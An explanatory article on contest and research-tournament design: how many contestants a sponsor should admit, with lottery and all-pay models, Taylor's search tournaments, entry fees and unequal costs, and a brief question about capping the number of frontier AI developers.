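# How many contestants should a contest designer admit? Research tournaments, restricted entry and caps on frontier AI developers

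## What a contest designer chooses, and what one more contestant changes

A contest is a competition in which every participant spends money or effort trying to win, but only the best or luckiest gets the prize. Election campaigns, lawsuits, patent races and football leagues are all contests. A losing candidate, for example, does not get back the money spent on advertising. Gordon Tullock's 1967 paper, an early landmark in the economics of contests, argued that firms spend most of a monopoly's profit competing for it. *An Introduction to Contests*, the opening chapter of a Cambridge University Press textbook, treats contests as a way to allocate scarce resources, distinct from both markets and commands.

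Contests other than wars have a designer, or sponsor, who fixes the prize, decides who may enter and sets the terms in advance. In 1829 the Liverpool and Manchester Railway offered £500 for the best locomotive, and George and Robert Stephenson won with the Rocket. In 1991 the US Air Force held a fly-off to choose its new fighter. Lockheed's F-22 won, earning a production contract estimated at the time to be worth more than $90 billion. Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (1999) gave both examples to defence buyers in *Acquisition Reform*.

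Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, gave two reasons why a buyer might hold a research tournament, in which it rewards the best innovation submitted by a fixed date, instead of ordering the research directly. First, the buyer cannot observe what goes into research, so a firm paid by the hour can bill for unproductive hours. Second, a court cannot verify the quality of the result, so if payment depends on an engine being good, the buyer can claim that it isn't. A tournament avoids both problems. The buyer promises to pay a fixed sum to one of the contestants, and a court can check whether it did. Since the buyer has to pay anyway, it gains nothing by understating the quality of the best entry. Fullerton and colleagues added that tournaments can save money, because a buyer who relies on rivalry need not monitor each firm's work. They cited a 1992 estimate that regulatory oversight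 consumed about 40 percent of the Pentagon's acquisition budget.

The designer still has to decide how many firms to admit, and practice varies widely. Florence opened the contest for its cathedral dome to all in 1418, received more than a dozen designs and chose one by Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million for a better recommendation algorithm and received submissions from 5,169 individuals and teams. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, found both cases puzzling because economists had mostly advised against free entry, which lets anyone compete. Taylor had argued for limiting the field, and two later models, by Fullerton and McAfee in 1999 and by Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, had put the ideal number at two. Some buyers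 do admit only two. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, gives the example of the US defence department, which picked two firms to compete for the Joint Strike Fighter and dropped the third, McDonnell Douglas.

### Three things a designer may want

Effort is whatever a contestant spends trying to win, in money, time or experiments. A designer may want each contestant to make a high effort, as a school does when it gives a prize for the best examination result. Or the designer may want high total effort, the sum over all contestants, as a company does when it runs a sales contest, because it keeps the revenue from the losers' sales too. Or the designer may care only about best quality, the quality of the winning entry, as Florence did in its dome contest, because it was going to build only one dome.

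These aims are distinct, although "more competition" sounds as if it should help with all of them. Fu and Lu (2006), in *Contest Design and Optimal Endogenous Entry*, distinguish them and observe that the organizer of a design competition probably cares more about the quality of the supplier it ends up with than about the contestants' total effort. Two standard models show how far the aims can diverge. In both, the prize is 100, the contestants are identical, and each unit of effort costs 1.

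### The lottery contest

In a lottery contest a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, as if effort bought raffle tickets. Suppose one contestant spends x while its rivals together spend Y. It expects to gain

100x/(x + Y) − x.

One more unit of effort adds 100Y/(x + Y)² to the expected prize and costs 1, so the contestant keeps spending until the two are equal:

100Y/(x + Y)² = 1.

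Identical contestants end up spending the same amount. With n of them, Y is (n − 1)x and the total is nx. Putting these into the equation gives

x = 100(n − 1)/n².

Total effort is n times each contestant's effort, or 100(n − 1)/n. Each contestant wins 100 with probability 1/n, so its expected gain after subtracting its effort is 100/n². That is 25 with two contestants and 1 with ten.

### The all-pay auction

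In an all-pay auction the highest effort wins for certain, and everyone spends their effort whether or not they win. No predictable level of effort is stable. If a contestant were known to spend 40, a rival would spend 41, and the bidding would rise until one of them did better by giving up. The leader would then have no reason to keep spending so much. Contestants therefore randomise, and the problem is to find how likely they are to choose each level of effort.

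Let F(x) be the probability that a given contestant spends x or less. A contestant who spends x beats all n − 1 rivals with probability F(x)ⁿ⁻¹, and expects 100F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ − x. It will randomise over a range of efforts only if all of them pay equally well. The range reaches down to zero, where effort costs nothing and wins nothing, so the expected gain must be zero throughout:

100F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ = x, which gives F(x) = (x/100)^(1/(n−1)).

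One contestant always wins the prize of 100, and contestants on average neither gain nor lose, so their total effort must average 100, however many of them there are.

The best effort is below x only if all n efforts are, which happens with probability F(x)ⁿ = (x/100)^(n/(n−1)). A quantity between 0 and 100 with the distribution (x/100)^a has an average of 100a/(a + 1), so setting a = n/(n − 1) gives an expected best effort of 100n/(2n − 1).

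| Contestants | Lottery: effort of each | Lottery: total effort | All-pay: expected effort of each | All-pay: expected total effort | All-pay: expected best effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 66.7 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 100 | 60 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 25 | 100 | 57.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 52.6 |

Going from two contestants to ten in the lottery raises total effort by 80 percent and cuts each contestant's effort by almost two thirds. In the all-pay auction, the same change leaves total effort unchanged and lowers the best effort by about a fifth, with nearly half of that drop coming from the third contestant. A sponsor who wants to maximize total R&D spending could therefore admit ten firms to a lottery contest. If the sponsor uses only the best entry, admitting ten firms to an all-pay auction would mean paying for a good deal of unused work.

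Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) proved in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that expected total effort equals the prize in every equilibrium, meaning every pattern of play from which no contestant would want to depart alone. But they also showed that there are infinitely many equilibria with three or more identical contestants, and the formula for best effort in the last column holds only for the one in which all contestants behave alike. At the other extreme, the third firm does nothing and the other two play as though it weren't there, which brings the best effort back up to 66.7. With three contestants, the remaining equilibria fall in between. Adding a third contestant therefore either lowers the best effort or leaves it unchanged.

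### How effort turns into quality

The table has no column for best quality because that depends on how effort affects quality, which neither model specifies. Corchón makes the simplest assumption, that a contestant's quality depends only on its own effort. Equal contestants in a lottery contest all exert the same effort, so under this assumption the best quality depends on how hard each one works, and it is higher with two contestants than with ten.

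Now suppose that each unit of effort lets a firm run one experiment, whose result is a random quality. If all experiments are equally promising, each is equally likely to be the best, so a firm that runs a third of them wins a third of the time. Incentives and spending are therefore the same as in the lottery contest. But the sponsor's best entry is now the best of all the experiments, so its expected quality rises with total effort, which is 50 experiments with two firms and 90 with ten. If results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of N experiments averages N/(N + 1), or 0.980 with two firms and 0.989 with ten.

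The gain is tiny, but it goes in the opposite direction. Two sponsors could see firms spend the same sums in the same contest and still disagree about how many to admit, because one wants diligence and the other wants a lucky result. The gain can also be larger. When results are evenly spread, there is a ceiling, and fifty experiments already come close to it. When a rare attempt can be vastly better than the usual run, the extra forty experiments are worth more. Boudreau and colleagues call the benefit of many independent attempts the "parallel path" effect and weigh it against each contestant's loss of incentive as the field grows.

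### Why one is too few

Under both views of quality, a single entrant has no reason to make an effort. The lottery formula gives an effort of zero for n = 1 because a firm with no rival collects the prize whatever it hands in. The sponsor could set a minimum standard, but to enforce it, the sponsor would have to prove in court that an entry fell short. A sponsor that could do that would have little need for a contest, since a contest relies on rivalry to motivate effort in place of an enforceable standard.

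This affects how to interpret the number two, which recurs throughout the theory. In Corchón's version, each contestant's effort falls with every rival beyond the first, and a lone contestant makes no effort, so two is the smallest field in which anyone makes an effort. The number does not come from a close comparison between two contestants and three. Anything that made a third contestant valuable in itself could change the answer.

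### Fees, fixed costs and unequal contestants

Even the case for a large field in the lottery contest is weaker than it looks. Two contestants who spend 25 each for an even chance at 100 can expect to come out 25 ahead, and a designer would like that money back. Fu and Lu let the designer charge an entry fee, a payment to the sponsor for the right to compete, and add the takings to the prize. They also gave every contestant a fixed cost of participation, which it bears once however much research it does; their example is the tennis player's air ticket to Australia, which gets her to the court and wins her nothing. The designer in their model sets the fee (or a subsidy, where fixed costs are heavy) so that contestants just break even. Whatever the designer puts in must then come out either as effort or as fixed costs, and so

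total effort = the designer's budget − n × the fixed cost.

With a budget of 100 and a fixed cost of 5 per contestant, the designer of a two-person lottery contest can charge each contestant a fee of 40. The prize then grows to 180, and each contestant spends 45 trying to win it. Total effort is 90, against 50 without the fee. With ten contestants, total effort would be 50, because fixed costs would use up the other half of the budget. With no fixed cost, total effort would be 100 for any number of contestants from two upwards. Most of the apparent benefit of adding contestants in the table therefore comes from rivalry using up the surplus that they would otherwise have kept. A designer who can charge for entry can capture that surplus more directly.

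The case for two contestants has so far assumed that they are identical, and it is weaker when they differ. Corchón describes a lottery contest in which one firm's effort costs a fifth as much as its rivals'. With the prize scaled to 100, the strong firm puts in about 69 units of effort against one weak rival and about 74 against two. The first weak firm cuts back when the second enters, but their combined effort is slightly higher than the first's was alone, and the strong firm responds by working harder. The expected quality of the winner rises from about 60 to 62, which is a small improvement but shows that two contestants are not always best.

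The opposite result appears when the designer can observe ability. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a designer who ranks all applicants by ability and admits only the top of the list. Each contestant knows its own ability but has to guess at the others', and infers from being admitted that its rivals will be strong. If the designer wants the highest single effort, it should admit two contestants and offer one prize, whatever the spread of abilities. If it wants the most total effort, and costs rise in proportion to effort, it should admit more contestants and split the budget equally among all but one of them. The best number to admit then grows with the number of applicants, though in a large field it never exceeds about 32 percent of them. With 1,000 applicants, the first designer would reject 998 and the second at least about 680.

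When should a designer turn contestants away, and does the answer carry over to somebody who is not running an ordinary contest? A regulator that licensed frontier AI developers, the companies training AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, could set a cap, a legal limit on how many may hold a licence at once. Like the sponsor of a research tournament, it would be choosing the number of contestants. But it would not be putting up the prize, and it might well want the contestants to try less hard.

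## The case for limiting entry when research is repeated search

Taylor treated research as repeated search, in which a firm pays for an experiment, sees how good the result is, and decides whether to pay for another. Keller, reviewing such models, contrasts research tournaments, where the end date is set and the quality varies, with patent races, where the quality is set and the date of success varies. One of Taylor's examples was a contest in the early 1990s for a refrigerator that used 25 to 50 percent less electricity and no chlorofluorocarbons, the coolants that damage the ozone layer. The sponsors picked Frigidaire and Whirlpool from 14 contestants to compete for the prize, and Whirlpool won.

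### Taylor's model

M identical firms compete over T periods. In each period, a firm may pay C to run one experiment, called a draw. The quality of every draw comes from the same distribution F, which everyone knows. No firm can see what its rivals have found. At the end, each firm submits its best draw, and the sponsor pays a prize P for the best submission. Before the research starts, the sponsor chooses the prize, the number of firms and an entry fee.

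Taylor proved that a firm should choose a stopping value z and keep drawing until it finds something at least that good. This value stays the same as the deadline approaches. A firm keeps its best draw, so by drawing again it risks only the cost of the draw. If one more draw is worth its cost with one period left, it is also worth it with five left. If it isn't, extra periods don't help, because the firm's best draw can only improve, which leaves less to gain from drawing again.

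To find how high z should be, take a firm whose best draw is exactly z, and let q be the probability that a draw falls below z. If the firm stops, it wins only if none of its M − 1 rivals reaches z in T draws, which happens with probability q^((M−1)T).

If it draws again, it gets past z with probability 1 − q. Each firm gets past z at some point with probability 1 − q^T, so on average M(1 − q^T) firms do. At least one does with probability 1 − q^(MT), and then the winner is one of them. Since the firms are alike, each firm that gets past z wins with probability (1 − q^(MT))/(M(1 − q^T)).

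At the right stopping value, the cost of a draw just equals what the draw adds to the firm's expected winnings:

C = P(1 − q)[(1 − q^(MT))/(M(1 − q^T)) − q^((M−1)T)].

Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, derive the condition in this form and point out that it does not depend on the distribution F. Firms care only about beating each other, so they care about a draw's percentile. How much better a top result would be than an ordinary one does not affect their behaviour, though it matters a great deal to the sponsor.

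Suppose that two firms can take two draws each and the prize is worth 20 times the cost of a draw. The condition puts the stopping value at the 76th percentile. A firm that stops there wins 58 percent of the time, and a better draw would raise that to 79 percent on average, a gain of 21 percentage points. One more draw has a 24 percent chance of being better, so its expected gain is 24 percent of 21 percent of the prize. That is about one twentieth of the prize, which is the cost of the draw.

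### Without a deadline

The case for a small field is clearest when firms can draw for as long as they like. Every rival then gets past z sooner or later, so a firm that stops at exactly z is certain to lose. The second term in the brackets disappears, the first becomes 1/M, and the condition reduces to

1 − q = MC/P.

So a firm stops at the first draw in the top MC/P of the distribution. If the prize equals the cost of 20 draws, the cutoff is the top 10 percent for two firms, the top 25 percent for five and the top 50 percent for ten. On average, two firms take ten draws each, five take four each and ten take two each. The average total is always 20 draws, so the firms together spend the whole prize on research however many of them there are.

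The sponsor nevertheless gets a better winner from two firms than from more. Accepted draws are spread evenly over the top MC/P of the distribution, and the best of M draws falls short of the top by an average of 1/(M + 1) of that range. The winner's expected percentile is therefore 96.7 with two firms, 95.8 with five and 95.5 with ten. With 20 firms, each would accept any first draw, and the winner would average 95.2.

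The same 20 draws can produce different results depending on how many firms share them, because a firm that draws repeatedly can respond to what it finds. A selective firm spends more when its early draws are poor, which is a sensible way to use a research budget. Twenty firms with one draw each cannot do this, since no firm's result affects whether any firm draws again. Two firms can do it quite well, though each still wastes some draws after the other has found something better.

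The differences in percentile are small for a sponsor with evenly distributed results, but they always favor the smaller field. With a prize worth 20 draws, two firms each keep searching until they have a result in the top 10 percent, while three firms each stop at the top 15 percent. The winner misses the top 5 percent 25 percent of the time with two firms and 30 percent of the time with three. It misses the top 1 percent 81.0 percent of the time with two and 81.3 percent with three. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that, for the same total spending, the smaller field is more likely to produce a winner above any given quality threshold. This holds for every continuous distribution of quality, so two is the best number of firms in their model even when rare results are worth far more than ordinary ones.

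A single firm would do better still if it held out for a draw in the top 5 percent. It would also take 20 draws on average, and would end up at the 97.5th percentile. But a lone contestant would stop at its first draw, so two firms are the closest a contest can get to a single diligent searcher.

With three or more firms there are also asymmetric equilibria, in which some firms search hard and others settle early. Ozdenoren and Erkurt set these aside as fragile. The firms that settle early make no profit and are indifferent to where they stop, but they would do better by being more selective if the others occasionally submitted poor work by mistake.

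This result is not Taylor's. He mentioned unlimited draws in a footnote but did not analyse them, and he argued for limited entry without recommending two firms as a general rule.

### With a deadline

If each firm has time for only one draw, it can't hold out for a better result, and each additional firm adds one more draw. With a prize worth 20 times the cost of a draw, up to 20 firms are willing to take part, and the winner's expected percentile rises from 66.7 with two firms to 90.9 with ten. The table applies Taylor's condition to deadlines between these extremes, with the same prize. All figures after the first column are percentiles.

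| Draws allowed per firm | Stopping value, 2 firms | Stopping value, 5 firms | Stopping value, 10 firms | Expected winner, 2 firms | Expected winner, 5 firms | Expected winner, 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | 66.7 | 83.3 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 76.2 | 84.0 | 81.1 | 79.6 | 90.7 | 95.0 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 83.7 | 51.9 | 90.1 | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| 20 | 88.9 | 75.1 | 50.0 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 95.5 |
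| No limit | 90 | 75 | 50 | 96.7 | 95.8 | 95.5 |

Two firms do better than five only when the deadline allows each firm about 20 draws. Without a deadline, each of the two firms would take ten draws on average, but a limit of ten is too low because firms can be selective only if they can keep searching when they are unlucky.

The row for two draws also contradicts Taylor's claim that the stopping value always falls as the number of firms rises. He rejected free entry on that basis, arguing that each added rival reduces every researcher's effort. In the table, the stopping value rises from the 76th percentile with two firms to the 84th with five, and falls only as more firms enter.

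Ozdenoren and Erkurt traced the mistake to an equation in Taylor's technical appendix that includes only one of the two effects of an additional rival. Taylor included the discouragement effect, in which firms have less reason to pay for another draw because even a good one is less likely to win against more rivals. He left out that a mediocre draw also becomes less likely to win, which makes stopping less attractive.

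The two-draw example shows how the second effect can be larger. With two firms, each stops at the 76th percentile, and a firm that stops exactly there wins 58 percent of the time. If a third firm enters and the stopping value stays the same, that chance drops to 34 percent. The chance of winning with a draw above the stopping value drops less, from 79 to 64 percent. Another draw that succeeds now raises a firm's chance of winning by 30 percentage points instead of 21, so all three firms raise their stopping value to the 81st percentile.

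As more firms join, the chance of winning with a mediocre draw gets so close to zero that it has little further to fall, and discouragement then dominates. With two draws each and a prize worth 20, the stopping value peaks at six firms and falls to the 33rd percentile by fifteen. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that the stopping value never has more than one peak. They find the same rise and fall when firms have two draws and cannot go back to a result they have passed over. Without a deadline, a firm that stops at z is certain to lose anyway, so only discouragement remains and Taylor's claim is correct.

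Taylor has since corrected the omission himself. According to Ozdenoren and Erkurt, he, Brookins and Usvitskiy found it independently in a June 2026 working paper, using a continuous-time version of the model. They also found that the peak moves to smaller fields as the contest gets longer.

The correction removes part of the original case against free entry. In a long contest, or a short one that is already crowded, each extra firm still makes the others search less. But in a short contest with few firms, an extra firm adds its own draws and makes the others search more, so the sponsor has no reason to exclude it for fear of discouraging them.

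### What the entry fee does

There is still a case for limiting entry in a short contest, but it depends more on money than on effort. When two firms with two draws each compete for a prize equal to the cost of 20 draws, they spend only about 3.5 draws' worth on research between them. Each can expect a profit of about 8.2 draws' worth, so the sponsor pays far more than the research costs.

An entry fee recovers this surplus, as it did in the lottery contest. Taylor's sponsor sets the fee equal to each firm's expected profit, so the sponsor's payment, net of fees, equals the cost of the research. The sponsor therefore has reason to want research only as long as it is worth its cost. Fullerton and colleagues credit the combination of limited entry and a fee with producing an efficient amount of research.

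Fees also change the comparison in the table. For the same prize, ten firms with two draws each produce a much better winner than two firms do. But the ten spend about 18 draws' worth on research and can each expect a profit worth only 0.2 draws, so the sponsor can recover almost nothing through fees. After fees, the sponsor pays five times as much for the better winner. Whether the improvement is worth that depends on the value of quality, which the calculation does not yet include.

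### How good an innovation to aim for

Suppose that an innovation may be worth anything from nothing to $100 million, with every value equally likely, and that a draw costs $500,000. A sponsor that could do the research itself would stop once it had an innovation worth at least $90 million. At $90 million, another draw would have a 10 percent chance of doing better, by $5 million on average, so its expected gain would be $500,000, the same as its cost. On average, this sponsor gains $90 million after paying for the research.

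Two competing firms can't reproduce this, even without a deadline, because neither knows when the other has succeeded. With a prize of $10 million, both would keep searching until they had an innovation worth at least $90 million. The winning innovation would be worth $96.7 million on average, leaving the sponsor with $86.7 million, and much of the spending would go on draws one firm took after the other had found a good enough innovation. The sponsor would do better with a prize of $5.8 million. Each firm would then stop once it had an innovation worth at least about $83 million, and the winning innovation would be worth $94.2 million on average, leaving the sponsor with $88.5 million.

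Taylor said the sponsor must balance overshooting the efficient quality against falling short of it. Ozdenoren and Erkurt sum up his advice as "aim short", meaning that the sponsor should set a prize that makes firms stop at a lower quality than a single well-informed searcher would. In the example, the smaller prize sometimes gets the sponsor an innovation worth less than $90 million, but it saves more by reducing duplicated research than it loses in quality.

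The same method gives the best number of firms, with the prize adjusted for each number. Without a deadline, the amount the sponsor keeps falls from $88.5 million with two firms to $87.8 million with three, $87.1 million with five and $86.5 million with ten. If each firm may take two draws and the sponsor charges a fee, the best number is seven, and the sponsor keeps $86.7 million. If each may take only one draw, the best number is thirteen, and the sponsor keeps $86.4 million.

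Free entry does about as well as that last figure whatever the deadline. The sponsor announces a prize of around $6.5 million, firms enter until there is no profit left, and nearly all of them accept the first thing they find. So with no deadline, limiting entry is worth about $2 million, the cost of four draws. When firms have two draws each, it is worth about $300,000, less than the cost of one draw. When they have one draw each, it has no benefit, because a $6.5 million prize attracts exactly thirteen firms without the sponsor turning any away.

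These figures depend on quality being evenly distributed up to a maximum of $100 million. Ozdenoren and Erkurt also consider Pareto distributions, in which a few results are far better than the rest. If each firm can make only a limited number of draws, then for any number of firms there is a distribution extreme enough that admitting more would be better. They compare this case to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that funded many Covid-19 vaccine candidates in parallel under severe time pressure. They contrast it with breakthroughs in basic science such as CRISPR gene editing, which small groups tend to make over long periods. The examples are only suggestive, since vaccine developers were not competing for one fixed prize.

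To use these results, a sponsor would need to know the chance of an exceptional innovation, while the average value hardly matters. If every innovation became $10 million more valuable, the best prize would not change, because the sponsor would gain the extra $10 million however hard the firms searched. A longer upper tail in the distribution of values, however, makes it worth paying firms to be more selective.

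Without a deadline, the sponsor cannot avoid discouraging a large field by offering several prizes. A draw that exceeds the stopping value is equally likely to finish in any place, so a firm deciding whether to draw again considers only the average prize and what it would get for coming last. Splitting a fixed budget among the higher places therefore changes nothing as long as last place gets nothing, and a payment for last place makes firms search less.

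### Do people search this way?

The stopping value is hard to calculate, so real contestants might use a cruder rule. Fullerton and McKee (1999), in *An Experimental Investigation of Research Tournaments*, tested whether people follow a stopping rule or a rule of thumb, such as fixing the number of draws in advance. Fullerton and colleagues gave a shorter account of the experiments. The subjects were 103 undergraduates at the University of New Mexico, who started each round with enough laboratory money to pay for a draw in every period. Each draw was a number from 0 to 999, all equally likely, and the highest number in the group won the prize. Subjects knew the cost of a draw, the size of their group and the maximum number of draws, and they changed groups after every round. The five treatments differed in group size, maximum number of draws and prize.

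Most subjects followed a stopping rule, but they did not all use the same one, although in theory identical contestants should. Some stopped too early and some too late. On average, the results were close to Taylor's predictions. Whenever the theory predicted a higher winning number in one treatment than in another, or a larger share of the prize spent on draws, the difference was in the predicted direction.

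In four of the five treatments, subjects took slightly fewer draws than predicted. They took more than predicted in the treatment that combined many competitors with a long horizon. Fullerton and colleagues attribute this pattern to differences in how much subjects want to search. With only two periods, those who want to search a lot run out of time before they can make up for those who search little, but in a long contest they can more than make up for them.

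Fullerton and colleagues warned that a sponsor who invites too many firms, or lets a contest run too long, might bankrupt some of them. The theory helps explain why the danger would be greatest when both happen together. Two firms with two draws each can expect a profit worth eight draws, so a firm that searches too much can still make a profit. In a long contest with no entry fee, the expected profit is close to zero, so any excess searching leads to a loss. The researchers thought the excess searching would correct itself as firms learned or dropped out, but they doubted that a sponsor who needed suppliers for later contests would want that to happen.

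The experiment is better evidence for Taylor's account of how firms search than for his advice on how many to admit. The treatment that produced the excess had both a large group and a long horizon, so it can't show how much of the excess came from group size alone. The subjects also all faced the same costs and knew the exact odds, unlike firms doing real research.

Later experiments suggest that larger groups might also overspend because of the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to keep spending because one has already spent a lot. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, compared Taylor's contest, in which contestants see only their own results, with one in which everybody can see the leading score. They also tested each subject separately for the fallacy. In groups of four, subjects who showed it took more draws when they were behind,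 but in groups of two the test did not predict behavior.

The leaderboard could do harm when the deadline was short. Subjects who were behind searched more than the leaders, but everyone searched less as the leading score rose, so a high early score could discourage the whole field. Hudja and colleagues showed that under a fixed deadline this discouragement can reduce both the number of draws and the quality of the winner, and their laboratory results were largely consistent with this. A sponsor who follows Taylor in limiting the field may therefore also want to keep contestants' progress secret.

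## The case for two contestants when the sponsor can charge for entry

Taylor's firms all had the same costs, but in reality one laboratory can often run an experiment for less than another. In *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, Fullerton and McAfee (1999) let costs differ and asked how many firms a sponsor should admit to get a given amount of research for the least money. For many patterns of costs, the answer is the two firms with the lowest costs. This result depends on the sponsor charging an entry fee, since without one it is usually cheaper to admit more firms.

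### How much research each firm does

Firm i buys zᵢ draws at a cost of cᵢ each, and bears a fixed cost of g for taking part. Unlike Taylor's firms, it chooses the number of draws in advance and does not look at one result before paying for the next. Every draw is equally likely to be the best, so the firm wins with probability zᵢ/Z, where Z is the total number of draws by all firms. If the prize is P, its expected profit is

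Pzᵢ/Z − cᵢzᵢ − g.

This is the lottery contest again, except that effort now costs some firms more than others. As before, the firm keeps buying until what one more draw adds to its expected winnings equals what it costs:

P(Z − zᵢ)/Z² = cᵢ.

Now add up these equations for the m firms that do any research. The left-hand sides come to P(m − 1)/Z. If S is the sum of the m firms' costs per draw, then

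Z = P(m − 1)/S,

and putting this back into the equation for a single firm gives its share of the research, which is also its chance of winning:

zᵢ/Z = 1 − (m − 1)cᵢ/S.

The share is positive only if cᵢ is below S/(m − 1), so a firm whose draws cost more than this does no research. The cutoff equals P/Z, which is roughly what a first draw is worth to a firm that has none, because the draw gives it one chance in Z of winning P.

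Suppose that four firms have costs per draw of 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. If only the first two competed, the cutoff would be 2.2, so the third and fourth would both want to join. But once the third joins, the cutoff falls to 1.85, and the fourth makes no draws even if taking part is free. Fullerton and McAfee proved that this reasoning always leads to a single outcome. It can be found by starting with the two cheapest firms, whose costs are always below the cutoff, and adding the next cheapest until one is too expensive, at which point all the remaining firms are too expensive as well.

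The best of 100 draws has the same distribution of quality whether two firms make them or ten. So the sponsor can choose the number of firms that provides 100 draws at the lowest cost, without knowing how likely an exceptional result is. It did need to know this under Taylor's deadlines, because each firm had time for only so many draws and more firms could mean more research. Here a firm can make as many draws as it is willing to pay for.

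### The cheapest number of identical firms

If every firm has the same cost c, then S is mc, and the prize needed for Z draws is

P = cZm/(m − 1).

A lone contestant does no research, however large the prize. With two firms the prize has to be twice the cost of the research, with three one and a half times the cost, and with a very large number only slightly more than the cost.

That seems to favour a large field, but the sponsor can get some of the prize back. Each firm wins P with probability 1/m and spends cZ/m on draws, which leaves it an expected profit of P/m² − g. The sponsor charges exactly that much for entry. It collects m fees, so its net cost is

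P − m(P/m² − g) = cZ + mg.

The prize has dropped out of the sponsor's expected cost. Since the firms break even on average, the sponsor ends up paying what they spend, which is the cost of the draws plus one fixed cost for each firm. The draws cost the same whoever makes them, so a third firm adds only another fixed cost. Two firms are therefore the cheapest choice, because a contest needs at least two.

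The table works this out for 100 draws, with a cost of 1 per draw and a fixed cost of 2 per firm.

| Firms | Prize needed | Entry fee per firm | Net cost to the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 48 | 104 |
| 3 | 150 | 14.7 | 106 |
| 7 | 116.7 | 0.4 | 114 |
| 10 | 111.1 | −0.9 | 120 |

With ten firms, the fee is negative. Each firm's expected winnings minus the cost of its draws are only 1.1, less than its fixed cost of 2, so the sponsor has to pay each firm 0.9 to take part.

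Keeping out the third firm saves the sponsor only about 2 percent of the bill, and this saving depends entirely on the fixed cost of taking part. If taking part were free, the sponsor would pay 100 with two or more firms. If it cost each firm 20, the sponsor would pay 140 with two firms and 160 with three.

The two-firm contest also requires large payments. Each firm pays an entry fee of 48, 2 to take part and 50 for its draws, for an even chance of winning 200. One finishes 100 ahead and the other 100 behind. In the model, the firms care only about their average profit, so they accept this. A firm that might not survive the loss would want a lower entry fee, which would raise the sponsor's bill.

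A mistake about the fee can be expensive too. Suppose the sponsor charges 49 because it has slightly underestimated how much the firms must spend to take part. A second firm would expect to lose 1 by entering, so it stays out. The first firm then collects the prize of 200 without doing any research, and the sponsor has paid 151, net of the fee, and received no research. The sponsor can avoid this by reserving the right to cancel or by charging a bit less. At 47, both firms enter and the sponsor gives up only 2 in fees. The danger is smaller with three firms, because if the fee is slightly too high and one stays out, the other two still compete and make a total of 75 draws.

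### What happens without the fee

Suppose the sponsor can't charge for entry, perhaps because the firms have no cash to spare before the research starts or because the law doesn't let a public agency sell places. The sponsor then pays the whole prize, which is 200 for two firms, 150 for three and 111 for ten. Admitting more firms now costs the sponsor less, because competition reduces the profit that the fee used to recover.

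This has a limit unless the firms have already paid their fixed costs, say because they own the laboratories. Ten firms would provide 100 draws for a prize of 111, but each would lose 0.9, so they would not all enter. The largest field that avoids a loss is seven firms, for a prize of 116.7. If the sponsor announces that prize and opens entry to anyone, seven firms will come, because an eighth would lose money.

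So with the same firms and the same costs, a sponsor should admit two contestants if it can charge for entry and let in whoever wants to compete if it can't. Admitting only two when it can't charge is the far more expensive mistake, because the sponsor then pays 200 for research it could have had for 116.7. Admitting three when it can charge wastes only 2.

The sponsor may be able to collect only a fraction f of the firms' expected profit. Two firms together expect to make 96 before fees, and three expect to make 44, so the sponsor pays 200 − 96f with two firms and 150 − 44f with three. Two firms are cheaper only if f is above 0.96, so the sponsor should admit a third unless it can collect almost all of the expected profit. The threshold is lower when fixed costs are high, because an extra firm then adds more cost. With a fixed cost of 10 instead of 2, the threshold is about 0.83.

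### When some firms are cheaper than others

When firms have different costs, a sponsor that charges them all the same fee can charge no more than the least profitable entrant will pay. That entrant is the one with the highest costs. The lower-cost firms would have paid more, and they keep the difference.

Fullerton and McAfee's theorem gives a condition under which two firms still cost the sponsor least. For the m firms with the lowest costs, the relevant ratio is the highest cost among them divided by their average cost. Two is the best number if this ratio never falls as m grows.

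Costs of 1, 1.2 and 1.5 meet the condition. The ratio is 1.09 for the first two firms and 1.22 for all three. The table breaks down the sponsor's spending when it buys 100 draws and each firm's cost of taking part is again 2.

| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | 220 | 185 |
| Entry fee per firm | 43.5 | 4.6 |
| Cost of the draws | 109.1 | 116.5 |
| Fixed costs | 4 | 6 |
| Profit kept by the cheaper firms | 20 | 48.6 |
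| Net cost to the sponsor | 133.1 | 171.1 |

Admitting the third firm raises the sponsor's bill by 38. About 7 of this comes from moving some of the research to a less efficient firm, and 2 is the extra fixed cost. Nearly all the rest, about 29, is profit for the two better firms. The third firm expects to make little from the contest, so the sponsor has to cut the common fee from 43.5 to 4.6, and the better firms pay the lower fee too.

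If the sponsor could charge each firm its own fee, it would collect all of that profit. Its net cost would then be 113 with two firms and 122 with three, so two would still be cheaper, though by much less. With no fees at all, the sponsor would pay the full prize, which would be 220 with two firms and 185 with three, so three would be cheaper.

The condition holds when costs rise in equal steps from one firm to the next. It can fail when an industry has one clear leader and a group of similar firms behind it, which is not unusual. If the costs are 1, 2 and 2, the ratio falls from 1.33 with two firms to 1.2 with three, and the net cost falls from 237 to 226. With only one weak rival, the leader keeps a profit of 100. A second weak rival adds about 9 to the cost of research and participation, but it lets the sponsor offer a smaller prize, which reduces the leader's profit to 80. Here the sponsor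 should admit the third firm even though it can charge for entry.

A falling ratio doesn't always mean that three firms are better than two. If the costs are 1, 1.1 and 1.1, the ratio falls slightly, but the third firm adds about 3.5 to the cost of research and participation and lowers the leader's profit by only about 3.1. Two firms are therefore still a little cheaper.

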